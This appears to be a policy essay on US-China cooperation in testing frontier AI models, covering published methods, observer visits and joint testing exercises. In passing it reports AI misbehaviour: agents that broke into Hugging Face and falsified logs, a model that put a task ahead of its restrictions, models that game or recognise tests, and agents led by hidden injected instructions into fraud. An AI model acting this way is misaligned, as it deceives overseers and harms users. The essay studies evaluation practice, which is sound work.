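Chinese developers publish few test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and the companies had published these results by the time of release for only nine models. The 3.6% may make the companies look worse than they are, because many of the 857 models were probably too weak to be dangerous, and the companies may test without publishing. More worryingly, no major Chinese developer had published results on cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model, according to World Journal's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, which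 relays a Reuters report.

Other organisations in China publish some of this information. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, runs a public platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that in late 2026 the company Fangcun AI published its own assessment of a DeepSeek model, which sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Fangcun develops AI safety products, so it benefits from concern about such problems. Still, a foreign institute may learn more about Chinese testing from these two organisations than from the official framework.

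The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed a more modest kind of sharing, in which China and the United States would use common terms for AI risks but keep their model parameters to themselves. A rival could use a model's parameters, or weights, to copy it, but would learn nothing about the model from a definition of "loss of control". Translation alone is a reason to write definitions down, because the Chinese word *anquan* appears as "safety" in the English title of TC260's framework and as the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the committee's own name.

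Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues since 2019 and have each published three reports on AI terms. Common terms would also help with exchanging technical best practices, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. But two governments that agree on how to define something could still get opposite results if they measure it differently.

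### A safety idea without the design

The United States once wanted the Soviet Union to have a safety idea, the permissive action link, while keeping its own designs secret. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. His government also wanted Soviet weapons to have locks, because a Soviet weapon fired without permission would have killed as many people as one fired on orders. Washington gave Soviet engineers basic designs, which they would still have had to adapt to their own weapons.

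Washington didn't have to trust Moscow to use the idea, because Soviet leaders didn't want a rogue officer to start a war. Similarly, a government that learns how to test whether a model is likely to escape its control will want to run the test properly, even if no foreigner is watching. The comparison is weaker for a test of whether a model can break into foreign networks. A government might run that test carefully but keep the result secret because it wants to use the ability.

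### How much trust publication needs

The trust threshold doesn't fit this level well, because a state that publishes a method cannot choose its readers. Honest and hostile institutes will both download it, so the benefit *b* and the loss *l* both occur. Publishing is then worthwhile if *b* is larger than *l*, however trustworthy any particular partner is. If a guide to logging and statistics brings a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.1 (invented numbers again), the testing body should publish it. If a chapter on its best elicitation techniques would add 0.5 to the benefit and 2 to the loss, it should leave that chapter out.

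Readers don't need to trust the publisher much, because they can try the method on their own models and drop it if it doesn't work. They don't have to give anything in return, although the publisher may gain influence, as NIST did when the Network built on its draft.

A published test method can't prove that its publisher follows it, so readers still need to trust the publisher. A government could publish an excellent protocol and then skip parts of it when an important domestic company wants to release a model quickly. If the publisher also releases its code and logs, a foreign institute can rerun the test on an open-weight model and compare the scores. Matching scores would be good evidence that the code works and that the publisher ran it properly that time, but they wouldn't be evidence about its tests of unreleased models, which outsiders can't rerun.

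### Training to the test

Publishing a test also creates a risk even if every reader is honest, because developers can train their models to do well on it. Withholding a few questions won't prevent this. As ISED points out, developers can generate similar questions from the published ones and train on those, so testers would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially. Testers are still debating how large that share should be. They would also have to keep developing new methods as developers adapt to the old ones, which would be hard for a small institute.

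This objection is strongest against publishing test items, but how a developer would use them depends on the test. Contamination will raise a model's score, which the developer wants on a test of useful skills. The developer would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous skills, so it might instead train the model to refuse or fail whenever a question resembles the published test. The model would then look safer than it is. A well-known question format could also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

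Testers may also want developers to train to a test. If a developer reads how a testing body measures refusals and trains its model to stop helping poisoners, the model is safer, provided that it also refuses harmful requests that don't resemble the test. Testers can check this with unpublished questions.

The objection is weak against most of the July guidance, because a developer can't train a model on advice about logs and confidence intervals. It will matter more if the Network publishes detailed guidance on agents. Useful guidance would probably have to describe the simulated environments in which testers place agents, and a more precise description would make it easier for a model to recognise that it is in one.

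## Observer exchanges

A government can let foreign specialists watch its tests to convince their government that it follows its published methods. There is no known case of this for frontier AI, but American regulators once spent years watching their Chinese counterparts test an airliner. In 2026 the two governments began talks that might lead to something similar for AI models.

### What the visitor sees

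In a briefing, officials tell their foreign counterparts how they test, but the visitors see only the slides and the presenters. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggested that American officials open the September talks with China by giving a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and taking questions. According to the American broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A briefing is easy to arrange because the host controls everything said, but that control also makes it weak evidence.

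Foreign specialists who visit a testing body meet the staff and see where they work, but don't see a test. They might discover that the body has only four engineers despite its impressive website, or that it runs risky agents on computers connected to the internet.

Visitors learn most when they watch the staff test a model. This is also the hardest form to arrange.

### Watching a live test

AI testing has no established procedure for observer visits, so this example is only a sketch. Suppose American testers invite Chinese specialists to watch a test of how often a model gets drug doses wrong. Reliability is a sensible first topic because Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries worry about it.

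The two sides first agree in writing on what the visitors will watch, whether they may take notes, what each side may publish afterwards, and what is off limits, such as unreleased models and anything to do with hacking.

Next, each side proposes visitors and the host's security service checks them. The host could mistakenly admit a spy, but it could also turn away everyone who understands the test. That would leave observers such as diplomats, who are unlikely to ask about technical details like the token limit. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

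Experts may also be reluctant to come. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to take part without worrying about future travel. She recommends virtual platforms or meetings in third countries. This would work well for a briefing, but observers meeting in a third country can't see how a Chinese or American laboratory isolates a dangerous agent.

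The host then clears a model and a set of test items for viewing. An open-weight model is the safest choice because the visitors could already run it themselves. The items should be retired or written for the occasion, since the visitors will remember some of them. If the host prepares 200 questions and the visitors pick 40 on the day, the result is harder to stage.

During the test, the visitors watch the staff load the model, set the limits, run the questions and grade the answers. Afterwards they ask about what they saw, such as how the testers tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it, who reads the transcripts, and what would have made the testers discard the result. The host will decline to answer some questions.

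Finally, both sides sign a note that records the date, the model version, the settings, the score, what the visitors couldn't see and which questions the host declined. The visitors' signature should confirm only what they saw. If it also meant that they accepted the score, the visit would become a form of recognition, which requires far more trust.

### What watching can and can't establish

Visitors can see whether the staff are competent and whether they follow their own written method, at least that day. They can also get some idea of how seriously the host takes the risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, makes this argument about talks between officials in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He writes that Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a risk, but that over the course of a dialogue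 it often becomes obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. The resulting confidence is in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions.

Watching a live test should give observers better evidence of a team's competence than a presentation would, because it is harder to bluff when dealing with an unexpected error. But a competent team might still work for a government that ignores its findings.

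Visitors can't tell whether the demonstration is typical. The host will probably show its best team on a good day. An evaluator embedded in a company for months has a better chance of seeing ordinary practice than someone who comes for two days.

Observers cannot tell whether a test's result is right. If the model saw the test questions during training, months before the visit, the score is unreliable even if every step the observers watch is done correctly. The model on the host's computer may also differ from the one the public will use. Observers might notice weak elicitation, such as a low token limit, but they would have to rerun the test themselves to find out how much it lowered the score.

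### The ARJ21

The ARJ21 is a regional jet and China's first domestically produced airliner. Its maker, the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (Comac), wanted certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) so that it could sell the plane more widely abroad. According to AVweb's *China's Airliner Program Stalled*, the FAA would not approve Chinese-developed aircraft until it could assess whether the Chinese authorities could judge airworthiness.

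The FAA therefore began to shadow the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) in 2010. FlightGlobal reported shortly beforehand that the FAA wanted to evaluate CAAC's ability to assess the ARJ21, and that Comac could apply for American certification if CAAC passed. Visitors to an AI testing body would likewise be evaluating the testers.

More than four years later, the FAA had randomly inspected 53 of CAAC's more than 300 tests of the plane and still had not finished (Wang, *Jet closer to market-entry clearance*, 2015). CAAC did not wait for the FAA and issued its own certificate on 30 December 2014 (AIN, *China Awards Type Certification of ARJ21 Regional Airliner*, 2014).

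Meanwhile, technical and bureaucratic issues had caused tensions between the two regulators. The ARJ21 entered service without an FAA certificate, which limited it to China and some countries in Asia, Africa and South America that accept CAAC's. A commentator quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe* thought the plane would probably never get Western certification. The United States and China did, however, conclude a broader aviation agreement in 2017. These details come from press reports, not official documents, and the figure of 53 comes from a speaker quoted in a Chinese state newspaper. What the FAA was watching and for how long is fairly clear, but what it concluded about CAAC is less clear.

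If the inspections were truly random, they were much better evidence than 53 demonstrations chosen by CAAC. For example, if CAAC had run 15 of 300 tests badly, a random sample of 53 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time, whereas CAAC could have hidden all 15 by choosing the tests itself. (This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a bad test and that CAAC took no extra care when they were coming.) With only two randomly chosen tests, the chance drops to about 10%. A short visit to an AI testing body would be closer to two tests than to 53, so it could miss most of what goes wrong there.

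The FAA also had leverage that AI testers lack. Comac put up with years of inspection because it wanted an American certificate. A Chinese AI company can publish a model's weights without anyone's certificate, so American observers would have to offer something else in return for access.

### What the visitors take home

Michael Daniel, a former FAA certification expert, told the South China Morning Post that the FAA's shadowing programme also provided Comac with technical assistance and experts. American aviation officials presumably didn't mind making a Chinese airliner safer, but lessons in AI testing can also make a model more capable.

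Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If direct technical exchanges are too risky, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead. This reasoning rules out observing most live tests of hacking or biological skills, where a good tester's prompts may be the most valuable information an observer could see.

The Chinese side has its own security and commercial worries. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defend the talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, and hosts who think their guests have come to gather intelligence will show them less. In Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese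 companies are afraid of revealing things that could hurt their reputation when they are already "fighting an uphill battle" globally.

Visitors also reveal information. If an American asks why the hosts didn't let the model use a particular tool, the hosts will guess that the tool works.

Since detection can't undo such losses, the host has to limit them beforehand by restricting the scope of the visit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that showing its best elicitation methods would bring the host a benefit of 1 if the partner is honest and a loss of 2 if not. The host then expects to gain only if the probability that the partner is honest is above about 0.67. If it uses standard prompts instead, the benefit might fall to 0.6 and the loss to 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.25. The visitors learn less, but a distrustful host might agree to the visit.

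Reciprocity usually means a pair of visits, ideally close together, in which each side hosts the same number of observers for the same number of days at a comparable test.

Equal visits may benefit one country more than the other. Sheehan notes that research on frontier safety is long established in the United States and newer in China, while Chinese regulators have years of experience with mandatory registration and testing of models. If each country watched the other run a dangerous-capability test, the exchange might therefore favour China. A fairer trade could be for American observers to see how Chinese regulators test models for registration and for Chinese observers to see a capability test, even though this looks less symmetrical.

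The choice of model is also political. In a post before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that its rules work equally well against its own companies. The Center for American Progress says many read this as a statement of China's conditions. Demonstrating American methods only on a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would probably confirm the complaint. Using an American model would also be difficult, because the White House keeps its framework for evaluating those models secret and would have trouble explaining why Chinese visitors could see a test that American voters can't.

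### How far the United States and China have come

After meeting in Geneva in 2024, the US and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

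China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Schelling warned against tying a small topic to a big dispute in this way, and keeping chips off the agenda only partly avoids this problem.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes both governments on these commitments, neither of which is about testing.

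In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could do this entirely through briefings, without anyone visiting a testing body.

The announced incident channel was also not yet operational days before the leaders met again, and communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He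 thought the technical staff for this could work through existing AI safety institutions. If so, the two countries' testers might at least meet through the channel.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account from Xinhua, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

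Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

None of these accounts mentions an exchange on testing. As of late November 2026, there was no public report of American and Chinese officials briefing each other on their test methods, visiting each other's testing bodies or watching each other's tests. Officials may have discussed methods privately, and they may yet do what Bessent expected, perhaps around the leaders' next planned meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

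### Whether to bargain

Advocates of talks disagree about what Washington should ask for. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share some methods and learn about each other's safeguards, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. He opposes bargaining, especially a deal in which China does more on safety in return for looser American chip controls. He argues that safety work requires sustained effort and that a government that does it as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only such a deal, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

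MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, also want technical experts to meet regularly and compare testing protocols and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Neither side's actions would depend on the other's. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, once the two sides have restored a minimum of trust.

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to produce five agreed results: an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a date for its next meeting, a declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The working group would compare how each side uses testing and restrictions to slow the most dangerous AI development. It would also explore what China meant by a proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously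 harmful capabilities.

The two camps agree more than they seem to. Both want experts to discuss testing regularly and say that this doesn't require mutual trust. Even the Center for American Progress doesn't insist on reciprocity everywhere. It thinks the United States might want to publish some safety practices whether or not China does, because safer Chinese models would be good for Americans too.

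Parallel action works well for briefings, since either side can give one without getting anything back. For a witnessed test, the parties have to negotiate the scope, the visitors and the return visit. MacCarthy and Schonander offer a useful precedent from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce this, but neither made its policy depend on the other's. They could likewise negotiate the terms of a visit without bargaining over whether each tests its models.

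A standing working group would also help visits continue through short periods of political tension. Xiao, who also favours a regular joint technical group, advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The leaders met anyway, but a visit by a dozen engineers is much easier to cancel than a summit. However, a government could also suspend a formal group in protest.

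The greater problem with the Center for American Progress' version is that it ties testing to slowing AI development. On 8 September, Bessent had rejected a pause, saying that China wouldn't pause. If experts could meet to compare tests only as part of talks on slowing development, they might not meet at all.

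## Parallel tests

In a parallel test, two or more testing bodies separately run the same test on the same model and then compare results. This can help observers who can't otherwise tell whether a foreign team's score is right.

The participants first choose a model they can all access. They then agree on the exact version, the test items, the elicitation method and the scoring. They should settle these choices before anyone sees a score, because a team with a surprising result will be tempted to adjust them.

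Each team runs the test on its own machines, preferably several times, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. The teams then exchange their results for every item, along with logs of what the model read and wrote. Teams that distrust each other can guard against copied scores by exchanging hashes, short codes computed from their results files, before sharing the results themselves. Any change to a file would change its hash, so neither team can alter its results unnoticed after seeing the other's.

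Finally, the teams look for the causes of any differences. In the Network's first joint exercise, this step corrected one country's score by more than six points.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they used public benchmarks that were not dangerous and were already too easy for good models. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise.

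On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Americans measured the model's accuracy at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

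The three also got different results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The Americans measured 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the British 73.3. This time the gap came from the prompts rather than a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The American score was closer to the model's best performance, and the other two were closer to what an ordinary user might get.

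Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages, so nobody could check their results in this way.

### Telling a real disagreement from noise

Suppose one institute reports that a model passed 72% of its test items and another reports 61%. If each used 100 different items drawn at random from the same large pool, one may simply have drawn easier items. Statisticians compare the gap with the gap that chance would typically produce:

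*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the pass rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. With 100 items each, *z* is 0.11/0.066, or about 1.7. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Researchers conventionally take a gap seriously when *z* is above about 2, which would happen by chance less than one time in 20. With 400 items each, the same pass rates give a *z* of about 3.3, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

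In a parallel test, however, both institutes use identical items, so neither can have drawn easier ones. The formula above counts that kind of luck as noise anyway. The right method is a paired test, which looks only at the items on which the institutes got different results. If the model passed *f* items only in the first institute's run and *s* items only in the second's, then

*z* = (*f* − *s*) / √(*f* + *s*)

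Suppose the model passed 14 of the 100 items only in the first run and 3 only in the second. The totals can still be 72 and 61, but *z* is now 11/√17, or about 2.7, so the gap is probably real. If these numbers were 30 and 19, the totals could be the same, but *z* would be only about 1.6. Two institutes that exchange only their totals can't tell these cases apart, so they should exchange results item by item.

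A high *z* shows that something differs, but not what. On the reading test, *z* is close to 19 for the American and British scores, but only because the instructions differed. On the maths test, the American and British scores differ by 1.6 points. If the published margins of 0.5 and 0.6 are standard errors, *z* is about 2.0, so a small real difference may have remained even after the three institutes had aligned their results. The British institute had used different worked examples from the other two, which might explain the difference. A paired test would give a clearer answer, though a difference of 1.6 points on school maths would matter little to a government.

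### One test in ten languages

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A third model graded the answers, followed by native speakers at the participating institutes. On average, the native speakers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

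Japan and Australia also ran the tests themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. For the other eight languages, the participants relied on Singapore's runs.

The grading model missed many unacceptable answers. Japan's team compared the grading model's results with human grades on 400 Japanese answers from each tested model. The grading model caught 41 of the 81 answers from the first model that humans found unacceptable, and 11 of 30 from the second. It never rejected an answer that humans accepted, so all of its mistakes about acceptability made the tested models look safer. Two institutes using the same grading model could therefore get nearly identical results even if both were wrong.

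Human graders also disagreed about a question on disabling copyright protection. The models gave similar answers in English and French, but the French grader thought the answer gave usable instructions and the English grader did not. Canada's team found that one question about pirating T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

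Translation can also change the test. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". If a model refuses the English prompt and accepts the Malay one, the difference in wording may be the reason, rather than inconsistent treatment of the two languages.

The second exercise also included hacking tests on Mistral Large. The UK ran these for all the participants, and the US and Singapore helped analyse the results. This time the participants agreed on the prompts in advance, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

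### Agents, fraud and leaks

The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. The Network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the testers used American code for one of the hacking benchmarks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

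Singapore led the first strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email and bank transfers.

In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent passed if it didn't follow it. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to carry out carelessly, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contains a password.

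Native speakers marked each run as a pass or a fail. Two other models, C and D, also graded the runs so that the participants could find out how far to trust automated grading.

| Model | Role | What the figure measures | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed weights) | Agent | Runs that humans passed | 33–57% | 46% |
| B (smaller, open weights) | Agent | Runs that humans passed | 14–35% | 23% |
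| C (large, closed weights) | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 15–36% | 23% |
| D (smaller, open weights) | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 23–41% | 28% |

The judges' averages come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges classed the request as harmless. In Mandarin, though, they were stricter than the human graders.

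The agents' low pass rates don't measure harmful behavior alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. Model B, for example, failed 77% of its runs but did not necessarily do something harmful in all of them. Lack of skill also sometimes made agents look safer. Canada's team noticed that when agents started a harmful task, they often finished it in English but only got partway in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. In Telugu, both agents agreed to pose as a phone company and send a customer a fake link for resetting a PIN, which they had refused to do in English.

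Korea's team compared English runs with runs of the same tasks in Korean and published the counts needed for a paired test. Agents passed in both languages in 62 cases, only in English in 50, only in Korean in 9, and in neither in 118. The pass rates are about 47% in English and 30% in Korean, and the paired *z* is 41/√59, or about 5.3. Treating the two sets of runs as independent would give only 3.9. There are more cases than tasks, so the team must have counted some tasks once for each agent, which means the true figure is probably a bit lower than 5.3. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation for the difference, but it could come from the translation or the graders rather than from weaker safeguards.

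The choice of grader affected the results. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English runs, and the Japanese and Australian teams report different pass rates for what appear to be the same runs. On the harmless but risky tasks, Japan reports a pass rate of 28% for Model B (7 of 25) and Australia reports 12% (3 of 25). To resolve this, the two teams would need to agree on what counts as a pass and when to set a run aside because a tool broke, rather than run the test again. Some graders set runs aside more readily than others.

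### How settings change a hacking score

The UK led the second strand. British, Australian and EU teams tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 79 hacking tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They first ran baseline tests, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each institute then changed different settings, and teams from Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results.

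| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Between 0.55 and 1.15 | Model E did much worse at high values; Model F changed little |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 | The estimate became more certain up to about 5, then hardly at all |
| Instructions | Two alternative prompts | No significant effect |
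| Tools | Python or the command line removed | No significant effect overall; agents found ways around the loss |

The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any of these settings did. With the standard instructions and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks.

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress and didn't benefit from a higher limit. A more capable model might benefit, so this result doesn't show that token limits are unimportant.

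The attempts also show that a single run is a poor basis for comparing two institutes' results. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. If the institutes had each tried every task once, they would have got different results on many tasks even with identical set-ups.

Seah and colleagues mistakenly attribute a drop in performance at high temperatures to Model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary. The detailed results show that the drop was in Model E, whose Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperature settings while the variety of its actions rose by about 142%. A foreign tester who read only the summary would lower the temperature for the wrong model.

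Some of the tasks were also faulty. One prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute using this task would have the same problem, so their scores might match and still be too low. Standardising set-ups leaves testers with fewer accidental differences to explain but makes them more likely to share mistakes. One solution is for each institute to run the test twice, once with the common set-up and once with its own.

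### Repeating a test or dividing the work

Much of the work in these exercises was not parallel testing in the strict sense.

| Exercise | What several members did independently | What members divided among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Maths and reading tests (US, UK, Singapore) | The 14-language test (US) |
| February 2025 | Tests in Japanese (Singapore, Japan) and Mandarin (Singapore, Australia) | Tests in the other eight languages (Singapore), hacking tests (UK), grading by language |
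| July 2025 | Grading of the English runs (Singapore, Australia, Japan, Korea) | The main fraud and leak tests (Singapore), variations in the hacking tests (UK, EU, Australia), grading of the other eight languages |

France and Korea also ran their own tests in the third exercise, but with different models or settings, so their results don't confirm Singapore's either.

Dividing the work makes sense for friendly countries. Singapore can't easily find graders who speak Kiswahili, and Kenya doesn't need to pay for computing power to repeat Singapore's tests. But a participant that only grades transcripts has to trust that they are genuine and complete. A rival would learn more from the first exercise, even though it was the smallest, because each institute produced its own results and had to explain them to the others.

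The July 2025 exercise appears to be the latest. In 2026 the Network has mainly published guidance. NIST confirmed in February 2026 that the United States was still taking part in discussions of that guidance.

### British and American tests before release

The British and American institutes went further than the Network in one respect, by testing models that weren't yet public. They had agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each shortly after the model's release.

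Both institutes tested the same model on the same broad topics, including biology, hacking and software development, but they ran separate, complementary tests. For hacking, the American institute used 40 public tasks, of which Claude solved 32.5%, slightly less than the 35% for the best earlier model. The British institute used a different set and measured a 36% success rate on apprentice-level tasks, compared with 29% for the best earlier model.

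The two institutes used different tasks, so the similarity between their figures for Claude is a coincidence. Their comparisons with earlier models seem to contradict each other, but the American gap is only one task out of 40. The joint tests gave each government a broader picture of the model than it could have got alone, but did little to check whether either institute had tested correctly.

The relationship continued after the change of administration in Washington. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described ongoing work with the two bodies, which had tried to break through the companies' safeguards and reported the weaknesses they found. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

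### Measuring the same explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union once needed a parallel test because they disagreed about measurements of nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States still hadn't ratified it in the late 1980s. The Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit, and that nobody could measure their explosions accurately enough from abroad.

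Part of the problem was that the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger reading on a distant seismometer. Experts disagreed about how much to correct for this. The Soviets still preferred seismic measurement, while the Americans wanted to put instruments next to the bomb.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union both measured the same two nuclear explosions. The Americans set off one in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviets set off the other in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each country sent a team with its own equipment to the other's site. The American team ran a cable down a hole near the device. The shock wave crushes such a cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Both countries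 also recorded the explosions at distant seismic stations.

They could now compare two countries' measurements of the same explosion, and two methods of measuring it. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström found in 1989 that the seismic and on-site estimates for the Soviet explosion agreed well. The experiment also showed that foreign teams could take measurements at a secret site on terms the host could accept. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol, which allowed on-site measurement of larger tests. The treaty entered into force that December.

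The experiment gave experts a Soviet explosion of known size to check their seismic estimates against, though it didn't directly settle whether earlier Soviet tests had broken the limit. AI testers could similarly begin by testing a model whose score they already know.

It was an observer exchange as well as a parallel test, because both teams had to be present to measure the same explosion. Parallel tests of AI are easier to arrange in that two institutes can run the same open-weight model thousands of kilometres apart. But the results are harder to compare than measurements of an explosion's size, because a pass rate depends on what the testers count as a pass.

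### Open and closed models

Parallel tests require little trust when the model has open weights and the test items are public. Each side can download the model, check that both have the same file, and run the test independently. If one side reports a false score, the other will notice that it differs from its own and can ask for the logs. A false score does little lasting harm, because each government still has its own result. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.2 (invented numbers), the trust threshold would be about 0.17. Even states that don't cooperate can test each other's open-weight models, as the American testing body did with DeepSeek's in 2025.

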